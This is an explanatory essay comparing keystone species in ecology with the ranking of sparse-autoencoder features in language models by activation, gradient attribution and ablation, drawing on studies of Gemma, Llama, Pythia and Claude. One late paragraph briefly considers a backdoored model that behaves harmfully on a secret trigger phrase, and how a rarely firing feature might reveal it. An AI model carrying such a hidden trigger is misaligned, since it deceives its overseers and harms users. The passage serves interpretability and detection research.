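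Some ecologists expect abundance to be a good guide to a species' importance in general, at least among plants. In his mass-ratio hypothesis, published in 1998, Philip Grime proposed that a plant species' immediate influence on an ecosystem is proportional to its contribution to plant production. If so, the dominant plants largely determine how the ecosystem works, and the number of rarer species makes little difference. Grime allowed that rarer plants might sometimes matter, for instance by affecting which dominant species grow back after a disturbance.

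One way to test this is to remove rare plants and leave the common ones. Melinda Smith and Alan Knapp (2003) did so in tallgrass prairie, and others have since removed the less common plants from a wet meadow and from experimental grassland. Plant production stayed the same or rose in these studies, according to *The role of dominant species in community organization and aboveground production* (Ohlert, Hallmark and colleagues, 2025).

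Ohlert and colleagues ran the opposite test for 23 years in two grasslands a kilometre apart in New Mexico. Blue grama dominates one and black grama the other, and each grass accounts for more than 80 per cent of plant production above ground. Every year the researchers removed the dominant grass from five plots in each grassland and left five others alone. Production fell in both grasslands, as the mass-ratio hypothesis predicts. Other plants had made up the whole loss in the blue grama grassland after 16 years, but they never did in the black grama grassland, where production was still significantly lower in seven of the last ten years.

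Removing blue grama cut production, as its abundance would suggest, but did much less lasting damage than its abundance would suggest. The removal was also incomplete, so some of the recovered production may have been blue grama growing back. After 23 years, it still covered 5.5 per cent of the ground in its removal plots before the annual cutting, compared with 25 per cent in the controls.

In both grasslands, the plots without the dominant grasses also gained other plant species, even as production fell. The choice of production as the response variable largely explains why the mass-ratio hypothesis does well in grassland. A plant's own growth is part of total plant growth, so a common plant will contribute a lot. An otter affects kelp growth only through its effect on urchins, and its biomass doesn't indicate how large that effect will be.

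Abundance can also predict effects on other species. In *Predicting community persistence based on different methods of species ranking*, Fowler (2005) simulated communities of four to ten species, all competing with one another, and removed each species in turn. Removing the most abundant species was most likely to drive others extinct. Abundance was a better guide than competitive ability, which Fowler calculated from the strengths of the interactions. In a community of competitors, a removal can cause an extinction only by freeing one species to crowd out another. The simulations contained no predators, so they could not have produced a keystone predator like the ochre star. They suggest that abundance is a more reliable guide within a group of similar competitors than across a whole food web.

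### Why watching an intact community is not enough

Power and colleagues warn that studying what a predator eats can also fail to identify it as a keystone, precisely where its effect is strongest. Suppose a pond could support 1,000 tadpoles and 1,000 snails, but a fish keeps them at 10 and 900. The fish's stomach will contain mostly snails, because there are so few tadpoles left to catch. If the fish disappears, the snails increase by a ninth and the tadpoles a hundredfold. A count of the pond's animals would mislead in the same way, since the tadpoles are scarce because of the fish. Urchins at Amchitka were likewise small and sparse while otters were there to eat them.

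Statistical methods only partly solve this problem. In 2011 Nicholas Gotelli and two co-authors compared untouched samples of living soil crust from central Spain with and without a given species. They did not divide the differences by abundance, because doing so would have magnified the errors for rare species. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker report that the method worked, but strong interactions between species and unmeasured conditions in the soil could still distort the results.

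Ecologists have also not found a set of traits that identifies keystones in advance. In their 1994 survey, Menge and his co-authors found no trait that consistently distinguished communities with a keystone predator, not even a preference for eating the dominant competitor. Piraino, Fanelli and Boero (2002), in *Variability of species’ roles in marine communities*, note that keystone predators on rocky shores are often, but not always, very mobile and forage widely.

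Traits fail to identify keystones partly because the effect of losing a species also depends on what else lives there. Flying foxes, large fruit-eating bats, carry seeds on many South Pacific islands. Power and colleagues regard them as keystones on islands where people have exterminated the large fruit-eating birds, but probably not where the birds survive. On Mangaia, in the Cook Islands, one species of flying fox is the only flying animal left that can carry large-seeded fruit. On Guam, hunters had nearly eliminated the bats as well, and researchers there found no seeds that vertebrates had dispersed. Similar searches in Samoa, where bats were still common, found far more.

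Microbes may be at the other extreme. Yang-Yu Liu of Harvard Medical School and colleagues trained a deep-learning model on records of microbes from guts, mouths, soil and coral, then used it to predict the effect of removing each species. Quanta Magazine reports that the highest "keystone-ness" was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu thinks that many microbes do similar jobs and can replace one another. These results are a model's predictions, since nobody can remove one species at a time from a person's gut, but they suggest that a community need not have a keystone.

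### The dispute over the label

In 1993 Mills, Soulé and Doak complained that other ecologists applied the word "keystone" broadly and defined it poorly, and called it a dangerous basis for conservation. They proposed measuring a species' importance by the percentage of other species that a community loses after its removal. This measure ignores abundance, so a dominant tree could score as highly as a starfish. Mills later helped write the 1996 definition, which included abundance again.

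Criticism continued after that definition appeared. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker cite Stuart Hurlbert's *Functional importance vs keystoneness* (1997) and the 1993 paper for the criticism that attempts to identify keystones used weak methods and were openly subjective. They also re-examine the second example in Paine's 1969 note. Paine suggested that large snails called tritons protected the Great Barrier Reef by eating crown-of-thorns starfish, and that souvenir collectors had caused a plague of starfish by taking the snails. This example, one of the two that launched the concept, was probably wrong, because a triton eats only about one of these starfish a week, and outbreaks returned in 1979, 1994 and 2003, after the snails had gained legal protection in 1969.

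Researchers have gone on naming keystones by different standards. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker found that the species named in 2010 and 2011 included the Nile crocodile, a squid, a bamboo grass and a parasitic fungus. The European rabbit was called a keystone because its effect was out of proportion to its abundance, but the bearded goby was called one for its "unique ecological role" off Namibia, which is a different claim. Ishana Shukla's later list of 230 species has the same weakness as evidence, because she and her co-authors sorted the species into five types, from large carnivores to small mammals that modify their habitat, without testing whether each one met the definition. Menge told Quanta Magazine that the list summarised how people had used and misused the term. In 2002, Piraino and colleagues thought that few keystones had yet been demonstrated, though they added that some communities,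 such as plankton, are almost impossible to test by removing species.

Defenders of the concept concede much of this. The ecologist Diane Srivastava told Quanta Magazine that some of the interactions most important for stability are relatively weak ones, which work together like the many pegs that hold down a tent. She still finds the keystone concept useful because protecting or restoring one species can sometimes help many others, and she does not think this requires neglecting the rest of the system. Menge is less attached to the idea and is not sure it would be all that critical if people protected habitats and biodiversity in enough places. Anne Salomon stresses the need to know what each species does and eats before trying to manage it, and she uses Paine's words to teach this to her students.

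The distinction between keystone and dominant species is worth keeping, because measurements show that individual effects differ enormously among species. A ranking by biomass that works for snails grazing on kelp would miss the otter entirely. But the critics are right that the keystone label has been applied more widely than the evidence supports, and a list of species names is a poor way to record an effect that varies from place to place. A claim is more defensible if it names the place and the response variable along with the species. Paine himself came to accept that the ochre star's role had limits. Mary Power recalled him saying that it is "just another sea star" in the part of Alaska where its preferred mussel does not live.

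## Ranking features by how strongly they activate

Sala and Graham estimated a grazer's total effect on young kelp by multiplying the number of animals by the effect of one animal. Similarly, the effect of removing a feature from a language model is approximately its activation strength multiplied by its effect per unit of activation. Activation strength is easy to record because one run of the model gives it for every feature, so researchers often pick out the most strongly active features and assume that these matter most to the output. But the effect per unit of activation also varies greatly between features, and a list of activations does not include it.

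### Activation times slope

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a feature affects a model's output F, such as the log probability of the correct next word. F depends on the model's internal state x, which a sparse autoencoder rewrites as a sum of features. A feature with activation f and direction d contributes fd, so setting its activation to zero changes the state from x to x − fd.

The gradient of F, written ∇F, lists how fast F rises as each number in the state increases. Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of d, and adding up the products, gives the slope of F along the feature's direction:

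s = d · ∇F

This slope is the per-unit effect, the change in F for each small unit of activation. If it stays the same all the way down to zero, the effect of the ablation is

F(x − fd) − F(x) ≈ −f × s

The right-hand side is the attribution of the ablation. It has a minus sign because ablation removes the feature, so F falls if the feature was raising it. A single backward pass computes ∇F, which gives the slopes of all the features, whereas measuring their effects by ablation would take a separate run for each one.

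In an invented example, a model completing the sentence "The violinist picked up her" has three active features and gives "bow" a probability of 0.60.

| Feature | Activation (f) | Slope (s) | Estimated change in log-probability (−f × s) | Probability of "bow" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert halls and orchestras | 20 | 0.01 | −0.2 | 0.49 |
| Objects people carry | 10 | −0.03 | +0.3 | 0.81 |
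| Parts of a string instrument | 3 | 0.40 | −1.2 | 0.18 |

The ranking by activation is the exact reverse of the ranking by effect size. It also doesn't show that removing the feature for carried objects would make "bow" more likely, perhaps because that feature was promoting "bag" instead.

A feature's slope depends on which output the researcher measures, so the same three features would have different slopes for the probability of "violin". The slope also depends on the text, because the gradient changes with the model's state.

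Attribution avoids the scale problem that affects activation strength. Doubling the length of d halves f but doubles s, so their product stays the same.

The estimate can be very wrong if the slope changes between the current activation and zero. Similarly, a small cut in a predator population can change almost nothing, even if removing all the predators would transform the community.

### Removing features from a model that answers questions

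In the invented example, the slopes differ by a factor of 40. If the slopes in real models were similar to one another, ranking by activation would work well. Shu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using a dictionary of about 131,000 features at its ninth layer. They used a standard reading test in which each item has a passage of about 120 words, a question and a short answer copied from the passage. They kept only questions the model had answered correctly, so its starting score was 100 per cent.

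For each question, they ranked the features in two ways. The first used each feature's mean activation over the passage and question. The second, which they call GradSAE, multiplied the feature's activation on each token by the gradient of the model's output for its answer, then took the mean. They set the chosen features to zero on every token and had the model answer again. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched exactly.

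| Features removed | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 |
| Top 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 |
| Top 30 | 75.4 | 37.8 |
| Top 51, on average | 53.4 | 30.6 |
| Bottom 10 | 98.5 | 98.1 |

Removing the feature with the highest gradient score did more damage than removing the top twenty by activation, which left 85.5 per cent of answers intact. The top lists by gradient score and by activation, each with about 51 features, shared only 18 per cent of their members, so most of the features that mattered to the answer were further down the activation ranking.

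Comparing the lists for different questions about the same passage suggests why. When Shu and colleagues ranked features by activation, about 90 per cent of the top features were the same from one question to the next, compared with about 50 per cent when they used the gradient. For a test passage about rain and snow, one question asks what makes precipitation fall (gravity), and another asks for a further form of it (graupel). Features that respond to words about weather are likely to be strongly active for both questions, but they do little to help the model choose between "gravity" and "graupel".

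Removing the bottom ten features does no harm, but this result is less informative. About 100 features are active on a single token, and a passage has well over a hundred tokens, so the full list of active features must be much longer than 100, and those at the bottom are barely active. The result shows that the model can do without some of the weakest features, but not that it can do without everything outside the top ten.

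The gap between the rankings also appeared at layer 20 of the same model, where removing the larger set left 73.8 per cent of answers intact when features were ranked by activation and 9.1 per cent when they were ranked by gradient. Part of that drop reflects changes in wording, since the second figure was 38 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit for shared words. The gap was narrower in Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, where removing ten features left 80.0 per cent of answers intact with the activation ranking and 58.1 per cent with the gradient ranking.

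The gradient ranking had an advantage in these tests because Shu and colleagues calculated it separately for each question, from the same answer that the ablation was meant to disrupt. A ranking made this way may be of little use for another question. That limitation is acceptable if the aim is to explain one answer, and the results show that activation alone is a poor substitute for that purpose.

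They also tried to make the model answer a different question about the same passage. They removed the original question's top ten features and inserted the other question's top ten, along with their activation values. The model gave the other question's exact answer only 8.0 per cent of the time with the gradient ranking and 4.6 per cent with the activation ranking.

### Features that respond to words and features that promote them

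Steering means changing an activation to push the output toward some concept. A common way to choose a feature to steer with is to read the texts that activate it most strongly. If it responds strongly to words about hair, one might expect strengthening it to make the model write about hair.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this expectation with two scores. For each feature, they estimated which 20 tokens it would promote most if its direction fed straight into the model's final layer. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among those 20. A high score means that the feature responds to the same tokens it would promote.

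The output score measures whether strengthening the feature really promotes those words. Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times that of the strongest feature present. They then found the best-placed of the 20 tokens in the model's new predictions and calculated

(1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is this value minus the corresponding value before the change. It approaches 1 if an unlikely token becomes almost certain.

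They scored 100 randomly chosen features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. Few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Features in between mostly had low scores on both.

A feature at layer 8 shows the problem with choosing features by activation. It responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was about 0.000005. Moderate strengthening had no clear effect on the topic of the text, and extreme strengthening made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was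 a mess.

The "primary" feature affected the output through later layers, which used it as information about the preceding word to predict what usually follows. A feature with a low output score can therefore still influence the output, even though it does not promote the expected words. The score is also only indirect evidence about what removing a feature would do, because it is measured by strengthening the feature far beyond its normal range.

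The output score was useful for steering. Arad and colleagues used it to discard unsuitable features on AxBench, a public test of steering methods, and reported scores two to three times as high as those AxBench's creators had obtained with sparse autoencoders. Filtering accounted for only part of that gain, because their unfiltered features already scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, against published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Filtering raised the scores to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, improvements of about 90 and 20 per cent. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored higher, at about 1.07.

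### Why ordinary text does not reveal the slope

Guo, Li and Chen proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026) that recording how a feature's activation and the model's output vary together over many prompts, without gradients or interventions, is generally not enough to determine what an intervention would do. For example, if the right answer is more probable whenever a feature is strong, the feature seems to be helping, but that correlation generally doesn't establish the feature's effect.

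Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, a and b, and b equals 1 on every prompt in the data. The output could be F = a, or it could be F = a + 5(b − 1). Both formulas give the same output on every recorded prompt, because b − 1 is always zero. If an intervention changes b to 0, the output stays the same under the first formula but falls by 5 under the second. If the 5 were −5, the output would rise instead. No correlation, average or statistical test calculated from the recorded data can distinguish between these possibilities.

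The same is true in general. By running prompts, a researcher can learn how the output changes only in directions in which the model's states differ. If an intervention moves the state in another direction, the records are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless the researcher has other knowledge that rules some effects out. For a neural network, the researcher usually does, because the weights are available and the gradient can be calculated from them.

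Guo and colleagues compared prompts only if they had the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most eleven prompts. The states from eleven prompts can differ in at most ten independent directions, while the models they studied use between 768 and 4,096 numbers for each token. Unsurprisingly, more than 99.9 per cent of a typical steering change lay outside the directions that a group covered. They caution that a much larger collection of natural text could cover far more directions.

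Even then, a simple statistic could give the wrong answer. Guo and colleagues studied the common method of fitting a straight line that relates the output to a feature's strength, called a linear probe. The line's slope gives a prediction of what an intervention would do. They showed that its difference from the attribution is exactly

probe's prediction − attribution = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

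The curvature term, which the paper calls a Stein residual, arises because a line drawn between prompts can have a different slope from the output at each prompt. Suppose x is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output is x³. The line between the two points has a slope of 1, but the output's slope is 3 at both.

The omitted-variable term reflects whatever else changes with the feature. If two features always have the same strength but only one affects the output, a probe on the other will still show a strong relationship, even though changing that feature alone would do nothing. Sparse autoencoders can produce this by splitting one concept among several features that are active together. The term also covers changes at tokens that are not part of the probe's input.

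The covariance term matters when the size of an intervention varies from prompt to prompt, as it does in ablation. Suppose x is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is x²/4. Setting x to zero changes nothing on the first half, so the attribution there is 0. On the second half, it lowers x by 2 where the slope is 1, so the attribution is −2. The average attribution is therefore −1, but multiplying the average change in x, −1, by the average slope, 0.5, gives only −0.5. The discrepancy can be especially large for features that fire rarely.

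Attribution can also misjudge the size of an effect, as this last example shows. Setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, an average change of −0.5. The probe's estimate happens to be correct, but the attribution is twice the true size because the slope shrinks as x falls. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether attribution is the better guide in practice.

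### Predicted and actual effects in four models

Guo and colleagues ran the comparison on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, with a sparse autoencoder at one layer of each. The prompts covered eleven tasks, including capital cities, national languages, antonyms and arithmetic, and they used the log-probability of the right answer as the output. They chose features for each task mostly with FDFI, a statistical importance measure computed only from recorded activations and outputs.

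They then ablated one feature at a time on individual prompts, about 43,000 times in total, and compared the actual change with two predictions. One was the prompt's own gradient multiplied by the change in the feature. The other came from a probe applied to the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with actual change, gradient | Correlation with actual change, probe |
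|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's figures look worse than chance, partly because of the scoring. If a feature was inactive on the last token, the probe predicted no change, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a miss whenever the ablation had any effect. Probes that average over all the tokens rarely have this problem, but they still disagreed with the attribution about the sign in 16 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of probe, so reading a single token was only part of the problem.

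The gradient nearly always predicted the direction of the change correctly. It predicted the size less reliably in the two Gemma models, where the correlations were around 0.6. The gradient is good enough to tell whether a feature helps or hinders an answer, but a researcher who needs the exact effect would still have to run the ablation.

Steering experiments measured how accurate attribution's straight-line estimate remains as the push gets larger. For small pushes, attribution was closer to the actual response than the probe was in all 380 cases tested. When the push equalled a feature's highest recorded activation, attribution still had the right sign in at least 93 per cent of cases. At five times that strength, it was wrong by more than half of its own value for most of the features FDFI had selected.

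The same limit appeared when the researchers tried to pick the most influential feature from each of 28 lists, one for each suitable combination of model and task. For pushes of one standard deviation, attribution ranked the right feature first in all 28 lists. The FDFI ranking did so in 4 and the probe in 2, while random choice would succeed in about 3 on average. Attribution succeeded in 16 lists when the push equalled the feature's highest activation, and in only 5 at five times that strength.

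Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten features by several methods and ablated each set on fresh prompts, so that attribution could not benefit from having seen the same data. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in all 28 comparisons. They had larger effects than the sets chosen by FDFI in 23 comparisons, but the average advantage was too uncertain to rule out equal effects, and FDFI did better on average in Gemma 2 2B. A ranking based only on records can therefore sometimes find influential features, but it is not guaranteed to.

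### The feature behind "Turkish"

In one example, a feature's activation ranking was a poor guide to its effect on the output. Given the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI had selected and ranked 39 features for questions about national languages. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

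The top-ranked feature was also much more active. Removing it changed the model's state by 97.0 units, compared with 24.2 for the lower-ranked feature, but had less than a tenth of the effect on the log-probability. Per unit removed, the lower-ranked feature had more than fifty times the effect. On the scale the researchers used, the gradient predicted changes of 0.012 for the top-ranked feature and 0.224 for the lower-ranked one, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

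Removing either feature raised the right answer's probability, so both had been lowering it slightly. Neither ablation changed the model's top-ranked word. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, removing the lower-ranked feature raised the right answer's probability by only 0.014 and 0.007, so its large effect was partly specific to the question about Turkey.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI. Only one combination of model and task qualified. The example illustrates how the two measures can give different results, but not how often they do. The evidence for that comes from the 43,000 ablations, which the team had planned in advance.

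Their study covers one layer in each of four models, and its main analysis of Llama includes only 23 combinations of feature and task. It measures the probability of a fixed answer, which may not reflect what happens when a model writes freely. They also point out that attribution estimates the effect of a particular intervention, and does not establish that a feature is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, or the only mechanism behind it.

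### Overall disturbance and one particular behaviour

Activation strength is a much better guide to how much an ablation changes the model's predictions overall. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) reports 303 ablations of single features in Pythia-410M, a small open language model. It measures the effect of each ablation as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The rank correlation between activation strength and KL divergence was 0.896, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

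This is strong evidence against dismissing activation strength altogether, but it comes from one layer of one small model. The 303 ablations also involved only 57 features, so many features were ablated more than once. A feature's direction stays the same from one text to another, so its strength is likely to predict differences in the effect of ablating it well. The correlation might be lower if each feature appeared only once.

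The mathematics explains how strength can succeed here and fail for a particular answer. For a small change, the KL divergence after ablating a feature is approximately

KL ≈ ½ × f² × g

where g measures how sensitive the predictions are to the feature's direction. To find g, imagine raising the feature by one unit and recording how much the score of every possible next token shifts. Then g is the variance of those shifts, with likely tokens counting for more. The log-probability of one particular token changes by about −f × s, as before, and its slope s is the difference between that token's shift and the average shift.

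So g averages the squares of differences over the whole vocabulary, and s is one of those differences. Squares cannot cancel out, so g is large if the feature affects any of the likely tokens, while a single difference can be positive, negative or close to zero. Strength is also squared in the first formula, so if two features have equal sensitivities and one is ten times as strong, it causes a hundred times the disturbance. Differences in strength can therefore easily outweigh differences in g, but they cannot make up for a slope of zero.

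Suppose a model is completing "The flowers were", and a researcher is interested in the word "violet". The figures are invented.

| Feature removed | Activation | "red" | "blue" | "violet" | Other words | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.500 | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 0.300 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.093 |
| B | 3 | 0.508 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

Removing A disturbs the predictions about eleven times as much as removing B, as expected given that A activates more strongly. But removing B cuts the probability of "violet" by four-fifths, while removing A doesn't change it. Per squared unit of activation, B disturbs the predictions about four times as much as A. A still has the larger total effect because its squared activation is 44 times as large.

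The two measures are harder to separate when the word of interest is very likely. A word with a probability of 0.5 accounts for half the weight in g, so a large change in its log-probability necessarily causes a large overall disturbance. For a word with a probability of 0.01, even a drastic change can add little to the overall disturbance. Strength is therefore likely to be least useful for studying rare outputs.

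Activation strength was a poor guide to which features mattered for Gemma's answers in the reading test, even though those answers were usually not rare outputs, since the model had got them right. This may be partly because Shu and colleagues averaged activation over the entire passage, so a feature could rank high by being active on many sentences unrelated to the answer. Removing such a feature might change the model's predictions about those sentences without affecting its answer.

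Picozzi also tested the alternatives to activation strength. The formula with f² and g, which he calculated before each ablation, had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual KL divergence. Attribution had a rank correlation of 0.987 with the size of the effect on one selected token, but only 0.506 with the fraction of the total change in probabilities that fell on that token. Dividing the squared effect on the token by the predicted overall disturbance raised the second correlation to 0.935. A researcher who wants to change one output while leaving the rest alone would therefore do better to rank features by that ratio than by attribution or activation strength.

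## Features that fire rarely, and where their effect is measured

To give a feature a single score, researchers usually average the effect of ablating it over many tokens, including those where it is inactive. A rarely active feature can therefore rank near the bottom even if it has a large effect when active and every measurement is correct.

### Average effect and effect when active

Suppose feature A fires on one token in 100,000, and ablating it there raises the prediction loss by 5 nats. Feature B fires on half of all tokens, and ablating it raises the loss by 0.001 nats each time. Averaged over all tokens, ablating A raises the loss by 0.00001 × 5 = 0.00005, and ablating B raises it by 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, ten times as much. But on a token where A fires, ablating it divides the probability of the actual next token by about 150, which would reduce a probability of 0.9 to 0.006. Ablating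 B where it fires would reduce the same probability only to 0.899.

| Feature | Effect when active | Average over general text | Average over text where A fires on 1 token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The average effect measures how much worse the model would predict a given body of text without the feature. An engineer who wants to delete parts of a model with the least damage to its overall performance needs that number. The effect when active measures how much the model depends on the feature while it is in use. This is the relevant number for investigating why a model gave one particular wrong answer, or whether a secret phrase would change its behaviour. Ordinary text might not contain the phrase, in which case the average effect of a feature that responds only to that phrase would be zero.

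The average effect also depends on the text it is measured on, much as the ochre star's effect depends on the stretch of coast. In the last column of the table, A fires a hundred times as often as it does in general text, and its average is ten times B's, though neither feature has changed.

Rare features are easy to overlook and hard to measure. In a random sample of 100,000 tokens, there is a 37 per cent chance that feature A never fires, in which case its measured average effect would be exactly zero. Seeing it fire about 100 times would take 10 million tokens. It is more efficient to search for text where the feature fires, ablate it only there, and multiply the measured effect by the firing frequency if an overall average is needed.

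That search can also fail. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports an attempt to generate text that would activate each of 1,998 features, with eight tries per feature. At least one try worked for 42 per cent of the rarest tenth of features, 74 per cent of the second-rarest tenth, and 91 to 98 per cent of each of the other tenths.

Some evaluations exclude rare features by rule. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) includes a feature only if 2 million tokens yield at least 15 text samples that activate it. Feature A, with about 20 firings, would probably just pass, but a feature ten times rarer would not. A uniform random sample can also miss rare features without any explicit rule. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles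 and fires on about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random test set may well contain neither, in which case it could not show that the feature has two unrelated meanings.

Other work treats frequency as a sign of importance. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses features to select training data for language models. It bases a feature's importance on its mean activation over the dataset, on the grounds that a common feature is "probably important". This score doesn't measure the model's output and would rank A far below B, though it may be sensible for choosing examples typical of a dataset.

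### The same ranking on two kinds of text

The choice of text made a large difference in an experiment in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026). Sarkar and Deka scored the features of a small language model, Pythia-70M, by the average size of their attribution, then checked how highly these scores ranked 56 features that earlier researchers had linked to subject-verb agreement.

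When features were ranked by causal score on the grammar prompts, the top 5 per cent (1,639 features) included 55 of the 56 grammar features, and the top 1 per cent included 24. On general text, the top 5 per cent included only 4 per cent of the grammar features, about as many as a random 5 per cent of the dictionary would. So a causal score can be nearly useless for finding the features behind a particular skill if it is measured on text that rarely requires that skill.

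Averaging may also explain part of Sarkar and Deka's main result. They compared dictionaries ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of features that fired on more than one token in 10,000 grew about 16-fold, but the number whose average attribution exceeded a fixed threshold grew only about fourfold, from 328 to 1,427. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the layer has a limited number of directions that affect the output, and that larger dictionaries capture more of them, leaving fewer to find.

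However, every dictionary had the same average number of active features per token, so in a dictionary with 64 times as many features, each fired one sixty-fourth as often on average. When a feature fires less often, its average effect falls unless its effect when active rises to match. Some features may therefore have dropped below the threshold only because they had become rarer. In the largest dictionary, about three-quarters of the features fired on no more than one token in 10,000.

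### Whether rare features are more powerful

The evidence does not show that rare features usually have larger or smaller effects than common ones. Sarkar and Deka examined 20 dictionaries of four types. In three types, features that fired less often tended to have higher attribution, with rank correlations between −0.10 and −0.70. In the fourth, TopK, the correlation was +0.74. TopK dictionaries keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, and Sarkar and Deka think this rule ties a feature's frequency to its strength.

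Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, measured effects only at tokens where features were active. Firing frequency did not predict the size of the effect once he controlled for how far each ablation moved the model's state. Ablating a feature from the rarest tenth typically moved the state by 3.60 units, compared with 14.76 for the most frequent tenth.

That difference in size can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest tenth of features in a trained dictionary with features of similar frequency in an untrained, random one. The trained features had about two-thirds the raw effect of the random ones, but 1.7 times their effect per unit of change in the model's state. A researcher who looked only at raw effects could have concluded that training had done nothing useful for rare features.

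Even without a general rule, individual rare features could matter a great deal. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes some likely examples in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, a narrow subject in general text. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest recorded activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in code. Setting it high on correct code made the model invent an error message, and setting it strongly negative on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the error.

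These experiments show that a feature with a narrow subject can greatly change a model's behaviour but, like other steering tests, they are only indirect evidence of what ablating the same features would do.

A hidden trigger would be a more important case. If training had taught a model to behave harmfully whenever a secret phrase appeared, a feature for that phrase would not fire on ordinary text but might control the model's behaviour once someone typed it. To document this, researchers would need to report how often the feature fired and show that ablating it stopped the harmful behaviour. The steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet did not test this, and Sarkar and Deka studied prediction rather than harmful behaviour, so together they provide only weak evidence about rare features of this kind.

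### Features that fire on a tenth of all tokens

Dictionaries usually also contain some features that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, even though training is supposed to make features sparse. It is hard to tell what these features mean from the texts that activate them. Some researchers suspected they were artefacts of training and tried to remove them with an extra penalty.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took a dictionary for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the directions of its very frequent features from the model's internal states, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no very frequent features. As a control, they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of less frequent features, and the very frequent ones reappeared.

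If the training procedure alone created these features, they should have appeared in both cases. The result is good evidence that they reflect something in the model. Sun and colleagues found the same with dictionaries of two sizes, and training for longer did not reduce the number of these features.

Many of these features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Activations in these dictionaries cannot be negative, so it takes two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some of the features track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. It makes sense for a model to represent this distance at every token, since it helps predict, for example, when a sentence will end. In the dictionary for the final layer, about a fifth of the very frequent features raise or lower the probability of many words that begin with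 the same letter.

Other frequent features lie mostly in directions that have little direct influence on which word the model predicts next. But ablating some of them changed how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words much more than ablating randomly chosen features did. These features seem to help regulate the model's confidence. An experimenter who checked only whether the top prediction changed could easily miss their effect.

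Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the very frequent features, mostly in a single model. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparser features. The unexplained features could matter because frequent features account for a noticeable share of a dictionary's activation. Across hundreds of dictionaries, Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequent supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input, and over 30 per cent in some dictionaries. The features with the largest shares also tended to duplicate one another and to be harder to interpret.

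### Concepts that have no feature

Researchers can ablate only the features that a dictionary contains, and dictionaries miss many rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They called a feature "dead" if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features, roughly 12 million.

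Some features in the dead group may just be extremely rare. A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens has a 90 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

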